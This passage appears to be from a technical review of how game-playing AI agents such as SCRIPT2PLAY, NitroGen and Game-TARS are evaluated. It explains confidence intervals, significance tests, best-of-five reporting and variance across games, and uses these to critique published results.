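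The full SCRIPT2PLAY model scored 0.436 in LastStand, almost the same as the policy with all three groups. Leaving traversal out would probably have raised this score considerably, but then the model could hardly have moved along the obstacle course. The mean doesn't show this trade-off, because the policy with combat and dodging has the highest mean in the table, 0.606, above the full model's 0.594 on these games, but covers about 1% of the course.

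Liu and colleagues did not test the eighth combination, training on no Roblox games, which would show what the pretrained model can do by itself. Lin and colleagues tested a far larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, without game training. It scored 0.072 in MonsterShoot and 0.112 in ObstacleRun3D, where the dodging policy scored zero. Training on one narrow skill may therefore remove abilities that a pretrained model already has, although the difference in size makes this comparison loose.

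### Fine-tuning NitroGen on a new game

NitroGen's developers fine-tuned the model on recordings of a game left out of its pretraining, then compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same computation budget. They did this for a roguelike (a game with generated levels, in which dying usually means starting again) and for a 3D action role-playing game. The May 2026 copy of the paper, by Magne and colleagues, gives the task completion rates behind the headline figures.

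| Game and tasks | Recordings | From scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 60 h | 48.1% | 53.0% | 4.9 | 10% |
| Roguelike | 120 h | 57.8% | 65.6% | 7.8 | 13% |
| Roguelike | 240 h | 76.0% | 81.0% | 5.0 | 7% |
| Role-playing game, combat | 30 h | 48.3% | 73.3% | 25.0 | 52% |
| Role-playing game, navigation | 30 h | 48.0% | 60.0% | 12.0 | 25% |
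| Role-playing game, game-specific tasks | 30 h | 63.3% | 66.6% | 3.3 | 5% |

Pretraining helped in all six comparisons. Magne and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10% in the roguelike and 25% in the role-playing game.

For a model trained from scratch, doubling the recordings of the roguelike from 60 to 120 hours raised the completion rate by 9.7 points, about twice as much as pretraining did at 60 hours. If each doubling raises the rate by the same amount, pretraining on more than 1,000 other games helped about as much as 25 extra hours of roguelike recordings at 60 hours, and about as much as 40 extra hours at 120. These estimates are rough because Magne and colleagues do not report how many runs the rates are based on, even in the supplement to the conference version.

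In the role-playing game, pretraining helped most with combat and navigation, which occur in many games, and very little with tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics. Magne and colleagues conclude that NitroGen learned common skills but still needs training on what is specific to a new game. Similarly, SIMA 2 had trouble with the crafting menu in *ASKA*, which is quite unlike those in its training games, until it had practised in *ASKA* itself.

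Magne and colleagues suggest that the role-playing game gained more than the roguelike because NitroGen had trained on more games like it. Action role-playing games make up 34.9% of its training hours and roguelikes 4.9%. This is plausible, but the amount of fine-tuning data could also explain the gap. The role-playing results use 30 hours of recordings and the roguelike results at least 60, and pretraining often matters most when there is little data from the new game. Fine-tuning on 30 hours of the roguelike would make the amounts equal.

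The meaning of "from scratch" is also unclear. NitroGen's image encoder, SigLIP 2, is pretrained, and the paper does not specify whether the comparison network started with those pretrained weights. If it did, the gains measure what the game recordings added; otherwise, some of the gain could come from pretraining on ordinary images.

The equal computation budget also covers only the training on the new game, not the pretrained network's long training run before that. This hardly matters to a developer who can download NitroGen's weights, because somebody else has already done that run. But it matters when asking whether other games taught the network something useful or whether any comparable amount of extra training would have helped.

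*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026), which tests game pretraining on robot tasks, acknowledges the same limitation in its comparison. It also lists results for each of its 40 tasks, with 50 runs per task and version. Success rose on 24 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on six. The number of successes rose from 14 to 30 for placing two mugs on plates, but fell from 42 to 24 for putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket. NitroGen's averages could hide such losses, because Magne and colleagues report the fine-tuning results only by category or for a whole game.

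### Relative and absolute gains

If a success rate rises from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the two common ways to describe the improvement are

$$\text{absolute gain} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_0}.$$

NitroGen's 52% gain, the largest of the six in the table, is relative. The combat rate rose from 48.3% to 73.3%, a gain of 25 percentage points.

A relative gain is hard to interpret without the starting rate. An agent that improves from 2% to 3% has a relative gain of 50%, almost the same as NitroGen's in combat, but it still fails 97 times out of 100.

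The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. In the roguelike, pretraining raised the success rate by about five percentage points with both 60 and 240 hours of recordings. The relative gain in success was larger at 60 hours (10% against 7%), but the relative drop in failures was larger at 240 hours. The failure rate fell by 21% at 240 hours, from 24% to 19%, and by 9% at 60 hours, from 51.9% to 47.0%. All of these figures are correct, and a reader can calculate any of them from the success rates with and without pretraining.

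Liu and colleagues' Minecraft results contain a more extreme case. They trained pairs of policies, one on human play and the other on an equally small amount of scripted play, and tested them on tasks that both had trained on. With about half an hour of data, the script-trained policy scored 18.2% and the human-trained one 7.2%. With about 4.4 hours, they scored 50.4% and 30.0%. The script-trained policy's lead grew from 11.0 to 20.4 points, while its relative advantage fell from 153% to 68%. The set of tasks differed somewhat between the two tests, but the same scores on identical tasks would show the same pattern.

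A task with a starting rate near zero can dominate an average of relative gains. If one task improves from 1% to 10% and another from 50% to 60%, the relative gains are 900% and 20%, which average 460%, although both tasks improved by about ten points. Magne and colleagues' 25% for the role-playing game avoids this problem, since it matches the relative gain in the average completion rate, from 53.2% to 66.6%. Averaging the three relative gains would give 27%.

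### What "transfers to unseen games" meant

The sentence about unseen games in the abstract of NitroGen's January 2026 preprint gives the 52% figure without mentioning fine-tuning, which only the body of the paper explains. The technology news site The Decoder accordingly reported that NitroGen does up to 52% better in unfamiliar games than models trained from scratch.

In the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026, Magne and colleagues added the words "When fine-tuned" to this sentence and described pretraining as what transfers. Elsewhere in the abstract, they changed "strong competence" to "competence". They kept the 52% figure. The new wording describes the experiment accurately, but their project page still has the January abstract.

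*Kinetix* (2024), a reinforcement learning project with simulated bodies in a 2D physics world, shows how much zero-shot and fine-tuned results can differ. Its pretrained agent could not solve difficult versions of two standard tasks, Hopper and Walker, without further training. After fine-tuning, it completed both competently, which an agent trained from scratch could not do consistently. On a different Kinetix level, however, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

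*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), another reinforcement learning project, compared an agent trained from scratch, a pretrained agent with no further training (zero-shot), and the same pretrained agent after about 30 minutes of fine-tuning. The agent trained from scratch earned no reward on most tasks. Fine-tuning raised the zero-shot score in every case, by 340% on average. Comparing the three scores shows how much the pretrained agent could already do and how much it learned from fine-tuning.

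NitroGen's experiment does not include a zero-shot score, so the network that reached 73.3% in combat after fine-tuning on 30 hours of recordings might have started at 40% or at zero. Its score of 0.064 in the five Unreal games suggests that its zero-shot ability can be very low, but those games differ from the role-playing game in many ways. Running the pretrained network in the held-out game before fine-tuning would have provided the missing score.

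## What a handful of runs can and cannot show

If an agent reaches the goal in three of five runs, its published success rate is 60%. Five more runs of the same agent could easily produce one success, or five. To work out how much the first five runs reveal, it helps to treat each run as the toss of a biased coin. The coin lands heads with probability $p$, the agent's true success rate on that task, and the chance of exactly $k$ successes in $n$ runs is

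$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Nobody knows $p$. The runs only make some values of it more believable than others.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the policy always picks its most probable action and the game has no randomness, five runs from the same start state are identical, so they count as one test.

### Intervals for five runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The Clopper-Pearson method, usually called exact, sets the upper limit at the rate that would give a result this low or lower with a probability of 2.5%, and the lower limit at the rate that would give a result this high or higher with the same probability. For an agent that fails all five runs, the upper limit is the success rate $p$ that solves $(1-p)^5 = 0.025$, which is 52%.

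The Wilson method keeps every $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ is within 1.96 standard errors. It calculates the standard error from $p$ itself and not from the observed rate. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The table gives both intervals for five runs, along with two others explained below.

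| Successes in 5 runs | Exact | Wilson | Normal approximation | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 52% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 0% | 0.4% to 46% |
| 1 | 0.5% to 72% | 4% to 62% | −15% to 55% | 4% to 64% |
| 2 | 5% to 85% | 12% to 77% | −3% to 83% | 12% to 78% |
| 3 | 15% to 95% | 23% to 88% | 17% to 103% | 22% to 88% |
| 4 | 28% to 99.5% | 38% to 96% | 45% to 115% | 36% to 96% |
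| 5 | 48% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 15% to 95%. Even if it succeeds in all five runs or in none, its true rate could still be 50%.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many runs. Nine successes in 15 runs give an exact interval of 32% to 84% for the success rate, and 60 in 100 give 50% to 70%.

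NitroGen's published rate for each game comes from 15 runs, five on each of three tasks, so the runs are not like 15 tosses of one coin. If the agent always completes one task and always fails another, its total varies less from one test to the next than the coin model predicts, and the interval is a little too wide for those three tasks. It is too narrow for estimating performance on other tasks in the same game, because a different choice of three tasks could have produced a very different average.

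### Why the usual error bar fails

The most common error bar takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, but five results may be too few for the approximation to hold. The formula can give limits below 0% or above 100%, as the table shows, and it gives an interval of zero width when all the runs end the same way.

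In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how badly the normal approximation does. Their paper is about language models answering test questions, but the same mathematics applies to runs that either succeed or fail. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it less than 95% of the time at every test size, and only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

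With five runs, the formula can be much less accurate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five, and the formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. The interval also excludes the true rate when the agent succeeds once or never. As a result, the "95%" interval contains the true rate of 80% only 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the exact interval and 94% for Wilson's.

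Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact method usually gives wider intervals than necessary. The extra width guarantees that coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate is. That caution seems worthwhile for a claim that an agent can or cannot do something at all. Any of these intervals is far better than the normal approximation, and SciPy, a common Python library, can calculate them.

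The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same problem. It draws new samples from the observed results and measures how much the average varies among them. If the agent succeeded in all five runs, every new sample also consists of five successes, so the interval again has zero width. Across all the simulated tests by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely when there were few results.

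This may be relevant to the Minecraft experiment in which Liu and colleagues compared scripted and human demonstrations. They computed their intervals by resampling tasks within three groups, and the held-out combat group contains only 13 tasks. A moderately wider interval would still exclude zero at four of the five epochs, but it might not at the third, where the difference is 9.7 points and the lower limit is 2.1.

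### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the true rate lies within a given range, but it needs a prior, which is an assumption made before the test about which rates are plausible. Many readers mistakenly think a confidence interval gives this probability too.

If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after $k$ successes in $n$ runs the plausible rates follow a beta distribution:

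$$p \mid k, n \sim \text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k).$$

Cutting off 2.5% of the distribution at each end gives the last column of the table. After three successes in five runs, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 22% and 88%. These intervals are close to Wilson's, and in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both kinds contained the true rate about as often as they should, even with very few results.

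With so few runs, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Under the uniform prior, an agent that failed all five runs has an expected success rate of one in seven, or 14%, which is generous if most earlier agents hardly ever succeeded in the game. Someone who expected a rate of around 10% before the test might use Beta(1, 9) as a prior. After one success in five runs, they would expect a rate of 13%, compared with 29% under the uniform prior.

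Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior throughout so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars. They also checked cases where this prior is wrong because the models under test are mostly good or mostly bad. Coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's. The uniform prior is therefore a reasonable default for a published table, as long as the numbers of successes and runs are reported alongside it so that readers who prefer a different prior can redo the calculation.

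### Five identical results

SCRIPT2PLAY scored 1.000 in CueChase, the Unreal game about finding hidden triggers. Liu and colleagues give a confidence interval for each of its other scores in the five games, but not for this one. GameScaling-2B-S3 scored 0.000 in CueChase, with an interval of [0.000, 0.000]. Taken literally, that interval means the agent can never activate a trigger, which five runs are too few to prove.

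Both entries come from the same weakness in the formula. The printed intervals match the standard small-sample formula, the average plus or minus $2.776 \times s/\sqrt{5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. (The factor 2.776 replaces 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.) When all five scores are equal, $s$ is zero and the interval has no width, even though a sixth run could score differently.

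A CueChase run can be scored as pass or fail, where a pass means the agent activated every trigger. SCRIPT2PLAY passed all five of its runs, which by the exact method is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 48%. Its true average score could be much higher than that, since a run that misses one trigger still earns most of the credit. The published scores fit a game with ten triggers. In such a game, an agent that activates all ten in 80% of its runs and nine in the rest has a true average score of 0.98 and a 33% chance of five perfect runs in a row.

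GameScaling-2B-S3 activated no triggers in five runs, which is compatible with it activating one in up to 52% of runs. If it activated a single trigger in one run out of five on average, its true average score would be 0.02, but it would still score 0.000 in about a third of five-run tests. NitroGen's score in this game is exactly 0.020, which corresponds to one trigger in one run, so a single lucky activation separates it from a score of zero.

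The missing uncertainty also affects the overall result. Liu and colleagues give SCRIPT2PLAY's mean over the five games as 0.640, with an interval of 0.582 to 0.699. The calculation produces an interval of that width if CueChase adds no uncertainty. The effect is small here because the agent probably is very good at CueChase, but a benchmark with several perfect or zero scores could have a misleadingly precise mean.

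The experiment on groups of Roblox games also has zero-width intervals. Three policies trained without combat games each did no damage in ten MonsterShoot runs. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to 31% for each policy, and 30 failures with a rate of up to 12% if all three policies have the same rate. The conclusion that combat practice matters still holds, because the policies trained with combat data did so much better. But "[0.000, 0.000]" is the wrong way to write the interval. Liu and colleagues could have reported that 0 of 10 runs did any damage and given the exact interval for that proportion.

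Five runs can give a fairly precise estimate of an average if the score allows partial credit and the runs are similar but not identical. For example, SCRIPT2PLAY's interval in LastStand is 0.387 to 0.485. A success rate could not be this precise after five runs, because each run would count only as a success or a failure. But five similar runs may not include a rare, very different one, such as a fall in the first second.

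### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents is harder than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. Fisher's exact test is a common choice for small numbers of successes and failures. It fixes the total number of successes and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between two equally good agents. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant if its p-value is below 5%.

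The table shows some results for two agents with five runs each. The last column gives the Bayesian probability that the first agent has the higher true rate, again with uniform priors.

| Successes, first agent | Successes, second agent | Fisher's p-value | Probability that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.048 | 99% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.17 | 97% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.21 | 96% |
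| 4 | 2 | 0.52 | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 72% |

With five runs per agent, the difference between the agents is significant at the 5% level in this test only if they differ by four or more successes, so an observed 80% against 20% is not enough. Even if those are the agents' true success rates, the test has only a 38% chance of giving a significant result.

In samples this small, Fisher's test is stricter than its nominal 5% level. Two agents that both succeed half the time would differ by four or more successes in only about 2% of comparisons. The Bayesian column is less strict and gives the probability that one agent is better than the other, which is what most readers want to know. With no other evidence, an agent with four successes is a better choice than one with two. But there is a one in eight chance that it is the worse agent, so the result is a weak basis for a published ranking.

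The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the true difference. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each agent needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 90 runs per agent, and closer to 100 with Fisher's test. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385. With five runs each, an agent with a true rate of 70% has only a 64% chance of finishing ahead of one with 50%. They tie in 20% of such tests, and in 16% the worse agent comes out ahead.

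Developers can often improve a comparison by starting both agents from the same saved states, so that an unusually easy or hard start affects both. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using such pairs when they are available. But five pairs are still too few to show a difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Even if one agent succeeds and the other fails in all five, a two-sided exact test that counts only which agent won each pair gives a p-value of 0.0625.

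Scores with partial credit need a different test. Lin and colleagues report each average with a standard deviation, which measures how much single runs vary. With five runs, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.24 gives the margin of a 95% confidence interval for the average. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.416 in LastStand with a standard deviation of 0.257, so its interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.74. SCRIPT2PLAY's average of 0.436 is well inside this range, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two is better.

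GPT-5.5's lead over SCRIPT2PLAY in SceneEscape (0.720 against 0.420) is also less secure than it looks. GPT-5.5's standard deviation was 0.370, and Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, gives a p-value of about 0.16. GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower average of 0.680, but its runs varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.045), so its lead over SCRIPT2PLAY has a p-value of about 0.03. This is moderate evidence, because it is only one of several comparisons a reader could pick from the column. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also scored higher than SCRIPT2PLAY, at 0.660, which makes it more likely that the best commercial models really are ahead in this game.

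By contrast, five runs are enough when the difference is large compared with the variation between runs, as it is on CueChase. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.580 there with a standard deviation of 0.098, so an average of 1.000 is more than four standard deviations higher.

### NitroGen on memorised and generated levels

A test with few runs can also miss a real difference, and readers may then conclude that there is none.

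Magne and colleagues found no significant difference in NitroGen's performance between games with fixed levels, which it may have memorised, and games with generated levels. They interpreted this as a sign that NitroGen can both use what it has memorised and adapt to unseen scenarios. They do not name a statistical test, give an interval or list the games in each group.

One can still estimate how large a gap the evaluation could have missed. There are ten games with 15 runs each, or 150 runs in total. The paper describes only two of the games, both top-down roguelikes, as having generated levels. Assume that these two make up one group, with 30 runs, and the other eight make up the other, with 120. Assume also that about half of all runs succeed, and treat the runs as independent. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is then

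$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30} + \frac{0.25}{120}} \approx 0.10.$$

The observed difference would have to reach 20 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were 20 points, for example 60% on fixed levels and 40% on generated ones, the result would not be significant about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 29 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Even with the most favourable split of the games, in which five generated their levels and five did not, the evaluation would have 80% power only if the true gap were about 23 points or more. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation ignores differences in difficulty between the games.

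The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that memorisation does not help NitroGen. A gap of 10 or 15 points would matter to anyone who wants to use the agent on new levels, but this evaluation would probably not have detected it. Even if the two groups had tied exactly, the interval around the difference would extend about 20 points in either direction.

The other half of the claim, that NitroGen can adapt to levels it has not seen, requires only a success rate on generated levels that is clearly above chance, not the comparison. For example, if NitroGen succeeded in 15 of the 30 runs, the exact interval for its success rate would be 31% to 69%. Even the lower limit would show that the agent does more than replay memorised sequences, provided a random policy rarely completes the same tasks.

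To argue that two rates are practically equal, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 10 points. They would then need enough runs for the whole confidence interval to fall within that margin. With 200 runs per group and rates near 50%, the interval extends about 10 points on either side of the observed difference, so 200 runs would be barely enough even if the observed rates were identical. The comparison would also be cleaner within a single game, where the team could leave recordings of some fixed levels out of training and then test the agent on both those levels and the ones it trained on.

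### When three successes are enough

Five runs give a poor estimate of an agent's success rate, but they can be enough to show that it does better than chance. If a random policy completes a task in 1% of runs, its chance of three or more successes in five is about one in 100,000. An agent that succeeds three times is therefore almost certainly better than random, though its true success rate could be 15% or 95%.

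The strength of this evidence depends on the baseline success rate. The version of SIMA without language succeeded in 11% of its runs in *No Man's Sky*. An agent with that success rate on a single task would succeed in three or more of five runs about 1% of the time. If aimless play completes the task in 30% of runs, that chance rises to 16%, so three successes would be very weak evidence.

Developers therefore need more than five runs of a random policy to measure the baseline, because five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%. A random policy would have to fail about 370 times in a row to bring the upper limit of the exact interval down to 1%. These runs require the fewest resources in the evaluation, because a program that presses random keys needs no graphics card for a neural network and no human demonstrations. The baseline should also include simple behaviors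 such as running forward or standing still.

It also matters whether someone chose the task after seeing the results. NitroGen's evaluation has 30 tasks with five runs each. A policy with a 1% chance of success in every run would have a 78% chance of completing at least one of the 150 runs, so a single success picked afterward shows almost nothing about the policy's skill at that task. Three successes on the same task would still be impressive, because the same policy would have only about a one in 3,400 chance of achieving that on at least one of the 30 tasks.

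Showing that an agent cannot do a task takes many more runs than showing that it can. An agent with a true success rate of 45% has a 5% chance of failing five runs in a row. After five failures, it is therefore fair to say that the agent does not do the task reliably, but too strong to say that it cannot do it. The comparison of SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in Minecraft used 15 starting configurations per task. For any one of the tasks that the agents never completed, 15 failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 22%.

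Having few runs per task also matters less when the claim is about the average over many tasks. *Game-TARS* uses more than 800 Minecraft tasks, with at least three runs of each. Three runs are too few to learn almost anything about whether the agent can do a particular task, but an average over about 2,400 runs is fairly precise. The paper lists the average for exploring and handling objects as 72.0 ± 21.5. The table does not label the second number, but it is probably the spread between tasks rather than a margin of error. If the category has 100 tasks, a spread of 21.5 points corresponds to a standard error of only about 2.

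### The best of five

The ByteDance team tested Game-TARS on four unseen web games: a race, a jumping game, *Temple Run* and a flying game. They ran the agent and GPT-5 at least five times per game and reported the best of five results.

If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that the best of $N$ runs is a success is $1-(1-p)^N$. The table shows how quickly this grows.

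| True success rate | At least one success in 5 runs | At least one success in 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

If only the best of five runs counts, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed about 67% of the time. The last column applies to the count of Minecraft tasks that SIMA 2 completed at least once. Counting only the best run also makes good agents hard to tell apart, because an agent with a true success rate of 60% scores about 99% and one with a true rate of 90% scores almost 100%.

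The four web games are scored by time, level or points rather than success, so these percentages do not apply to them directly. The best result is still better than the typical one, and the difference grows with the variation in an agent's results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one agent always scores 100 in *Temple Run*, while another averages 80 with a standard deviation of 40. The second agent's best of five will average about 127, so it will usually rank first, even though the first agent would do better in most comparisons of one run each.

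The same rule applied to GPT-5, so it favoured whichever of the two was less consistent, which was not necessarily Game-TARS. The comparison with people is harder to interpret. The team recruited at least four people who had never played the games, and reported "their best scores". This could mean the best score in the group or each person's best attempt, and the paper does not give the number of attempts. If four people played once each, the best of them would be about 1.03 standard deviations above the average person, close to the agent's 1.16. If each had ten attempts, the extra chances and practice would have given the people an advantage.

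*Game-TARS* concludes that its agent performs close to the level of first-time human players, and better than them in two of the four games. The results support this for good runs but do not show how a typical run compares. The team already has at least five results for each game, so it could publish the averages without new experiments.

Reporting the best of several runs is reasonable if that is how people will use the agent. A player who can reload a saved game and recognise a success may not care that the first four attempts failed. The same is true of a developer who uses the agent to collect demonstrations and discards the failures. Extra attempts still take time, so the report should give the result as "67% within five attempts", alongside the 20% for a single attempt.

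## From a few games to a claim about unseen games

More runs in a game improve the estimate of how well an agent plays that game, but they don't show how well it plays other games. The same problem appears in robotics. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a cloned policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. They ran it 50 times in each of two settings that were not in its training data. It succeeded 38 times when no other red object was in view, and 4 times when there was one.

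Pooling the runs gives 42 successes in 100, with an exact 95% interval of 32% to 52%. The success rates in the two settings, 76% and 8%, both fall outside that interval, so it would be a poor guide to the rate in a third setting. Vincent and colleagues caution that their bounds hold only for the environment the runs came from. They also found that it is hard to predict which changes will worsen performance. In simulation, changing the colour of a cube barely affected one policy, but changing the colour of a square part made another perform much worse.

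### Two sources of error in an average over games

Suppose an agent plays $m$ games with $k$ runs each. Its average score depends partly on luck in the runs and partly on which games the testers picked, because the agent is better at some games than at others. If the games are a random sample from a larger collection and the runs are independent, the variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{games}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{mk}.$$

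Here $\sigma_{\text{games}}$ is the standard deviation of the agent's true average score across games, and $\sigma_{\text{runs}}$ is the standard deviation of its score across runs of the same game. Running each game more times shrinks only the $\sigma_{\text{runs}}$ term, while adding games shrinks both terms.

SCRIPT2PLAY's results in the five Unreal games give rough values for the formula. Its five average scores have a standard deviation of 0.32, and the intervals that Liu and colleagues report for each game imply a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs. Some of the spread between the averages comes from chance variation between runs, and subtracting it leaves about 0.31 for $\sigma_{\text{games}}$. The table shows what these values imply for other tests.

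| Games | Runs per game | Total runs | Standard error of the mean | Margin of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.142 | ±0.39 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.139 | ±0.39 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.100 | ±0.23 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.067 | ±0.14 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.048 | ±0.10 |

Doing twenty times as many runs in the same five games would hardly change the margin of error, but spreading the original 25 runs over 25 games would cut it by almost two thirds.

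The number of runs per game matters more when each run is scored only as a success or a failure. With an average success rate of 50% and the same spread between games, the standard deviation between runs of the same game would be about 0.39. With five runs per game, variation between runs would still make up only a quarter of the variance in the average score. Adding runs is better than adding games only when the agent does about equally well in all the games, or when a new game takes far more resources than a new run.

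In the formula, $m$ is the number of games, not levels or tasks. The 136 held-out Minecraft tasks are a good sample of things to do in Minecraft, but they all come from one game, so $m$ is 1 for a claim about unseen games.

By this standard, the 50 browser games that Jiang and colleagues used for Game2Player provide much stronger evidence than five games would. Their trained model's average progress was 17 points higher than its untrained counterpart's. If this lead varies between games about as much as SCRIPT2PLAY's lead over its closest trained rival does, the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance in the choice of games would not explain the result.

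### SCRIPT2PLAY's mean over five games

Liu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.582 to 0.699 for the mean of 0.640. This interval describes only how much the mean might change if the same policy played the same five games again.

For a claim about other games, the relevant spread is the one between the five scores: 0.374, 0.436, 0.972, 0.420 and 1.000. The usual small-sample formula gives

$$0.640 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{0.316}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.640 \pm 0.393,$$

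which runs from about 0.25 to the top of the scale. Leaving out single games gives a similar impression. Without CueChase the mean would be 0.55, and without ObstacleRun3D it would be 0.71. Removing any one of three games (those two or MonsterShoot) moves the mean outside the published interval.

The comparison with GameScaling-9B-S3, the best of the other trained policies, is more informative because both agents played the same games. SCRIPT2PLAY's leads, in the order of the scores above, were 0.291, 0.356, 0.192, −0.100 and 0.660, an average of 0.28. If we treat the five games as fixed and count only the variation between runs, the interval for this average is roughly 0.18 to 0.38, so SCRIPT2PLAY is clearly the better player of these games on average. If we also treat the games as a sample, the interval is about −0.06 to 0.62, with a p-value of 0.085. This suggests that SCRIPT2PLAY would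 also be better at other games of this kind, but the evidence is not conclusive. CueChase alone accounts for almost half of the total lead, and without it the average lead would be 0.18.

### Can five chosen games count as a sample?

Liu and colleagues picked the 3D games with instructions because these matched their training data, rather than drawing games at random. No formula can therefore guarantee 95% coverage for unseen games in general, even with the wider intervals. But this is a bigger problem for the broad claim than for the wider intervals, because choosing games that suit the training data probably raised the average, and widening the interval doesn't remove that bias.

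A reader who cares only about these five games can use the published interval. Keeping the tasks fixed is also standard practice in reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend a bootstrap that resamples the results within each task but keeps the set of tasks fixed. When they also resampled the tasks, their intervals for 55 Atari games became much wider, so the choice of games still mattered with eleven times as many games as in the Unreal comparison.

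Another objection is that the formula assumes a normal distribution, while the scores cannot exceed 1 and form two clusters, three near 0.4 and two near 1. Before cutting, the upper limit was an impossible 1.03. The conclusion can be checked without assuming any particular distribution. Suppose SCRIPT2PLAY would score below 0.374, its worst published score, in 45% of the games in some collection. Five games drawn at random from that collection would include none of these games about 5% of the time. The five results therefore cannot rule out, at the 95% level, that the agent would score below 0.374 in more than four games out of ten.

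Five games are also too few to estimate $\sigma_{\text{games}}$ well. The estimate is 0.32, but under the normal assumption the true value could be as low as 0.19. Even then, the standard error would be 0.085, more than three times the 0.026 from the runs. The limits of 0.25 and 1 are therefore unreliable, but the published interval is still far too narrow for a claim about other games.

### One training run and one checkpoint

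Liu and colleagues used a single trained model for their main results on all three benchmarks. This is enough for a claim about that model, but a claim about the method, such as "scripted play produces better agents", also has to account for random variation between trainings. If $\sigma_{\text{training}}$ is the standard deviation of the overall score between repeated trainings, this variation adds $\sigma^2_{\text{training}}/r$ to the variance of the average score over $r$ trainings. More games and more test runs cannot reduce this term.

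Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this problem for years. In their papers, a "run" usually means a whole training run. Agarwal and colleagues trained each of several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then examined what results fewer runs would have given. With five runs per algorithm, the interval for the algorithm SPR's lead over DrQ in median score was −0.09 to 0.18. They estimated that reliable medians on this benchmark would take closer to 50 to 100 runs.

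In a smaller example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate average. With 10 runs, several kinds of interval did not contain the true mean. The number needed depends on how much the results vary, so no fixed number of runs is enough in every case.

Developers will not train SIMA 2 fifty times, but they could repeat their smaller experiments. For example, Liu and colleagues trained seven policies on different groups of Roblox games, each for less than half as many steps as the full model. Training one of these policies three times on the same data would give at least a rough estimate of $\sigma_{\text{training}}$.

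Results can also change a lot within one training run. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two checkpoints of a robot policy for folding a towel. The policy succeeded in 56% of 50 trials after 10,000 training steps and in 92% after 70,000 more, although its error in predicting recorded actions fell by only 16%.

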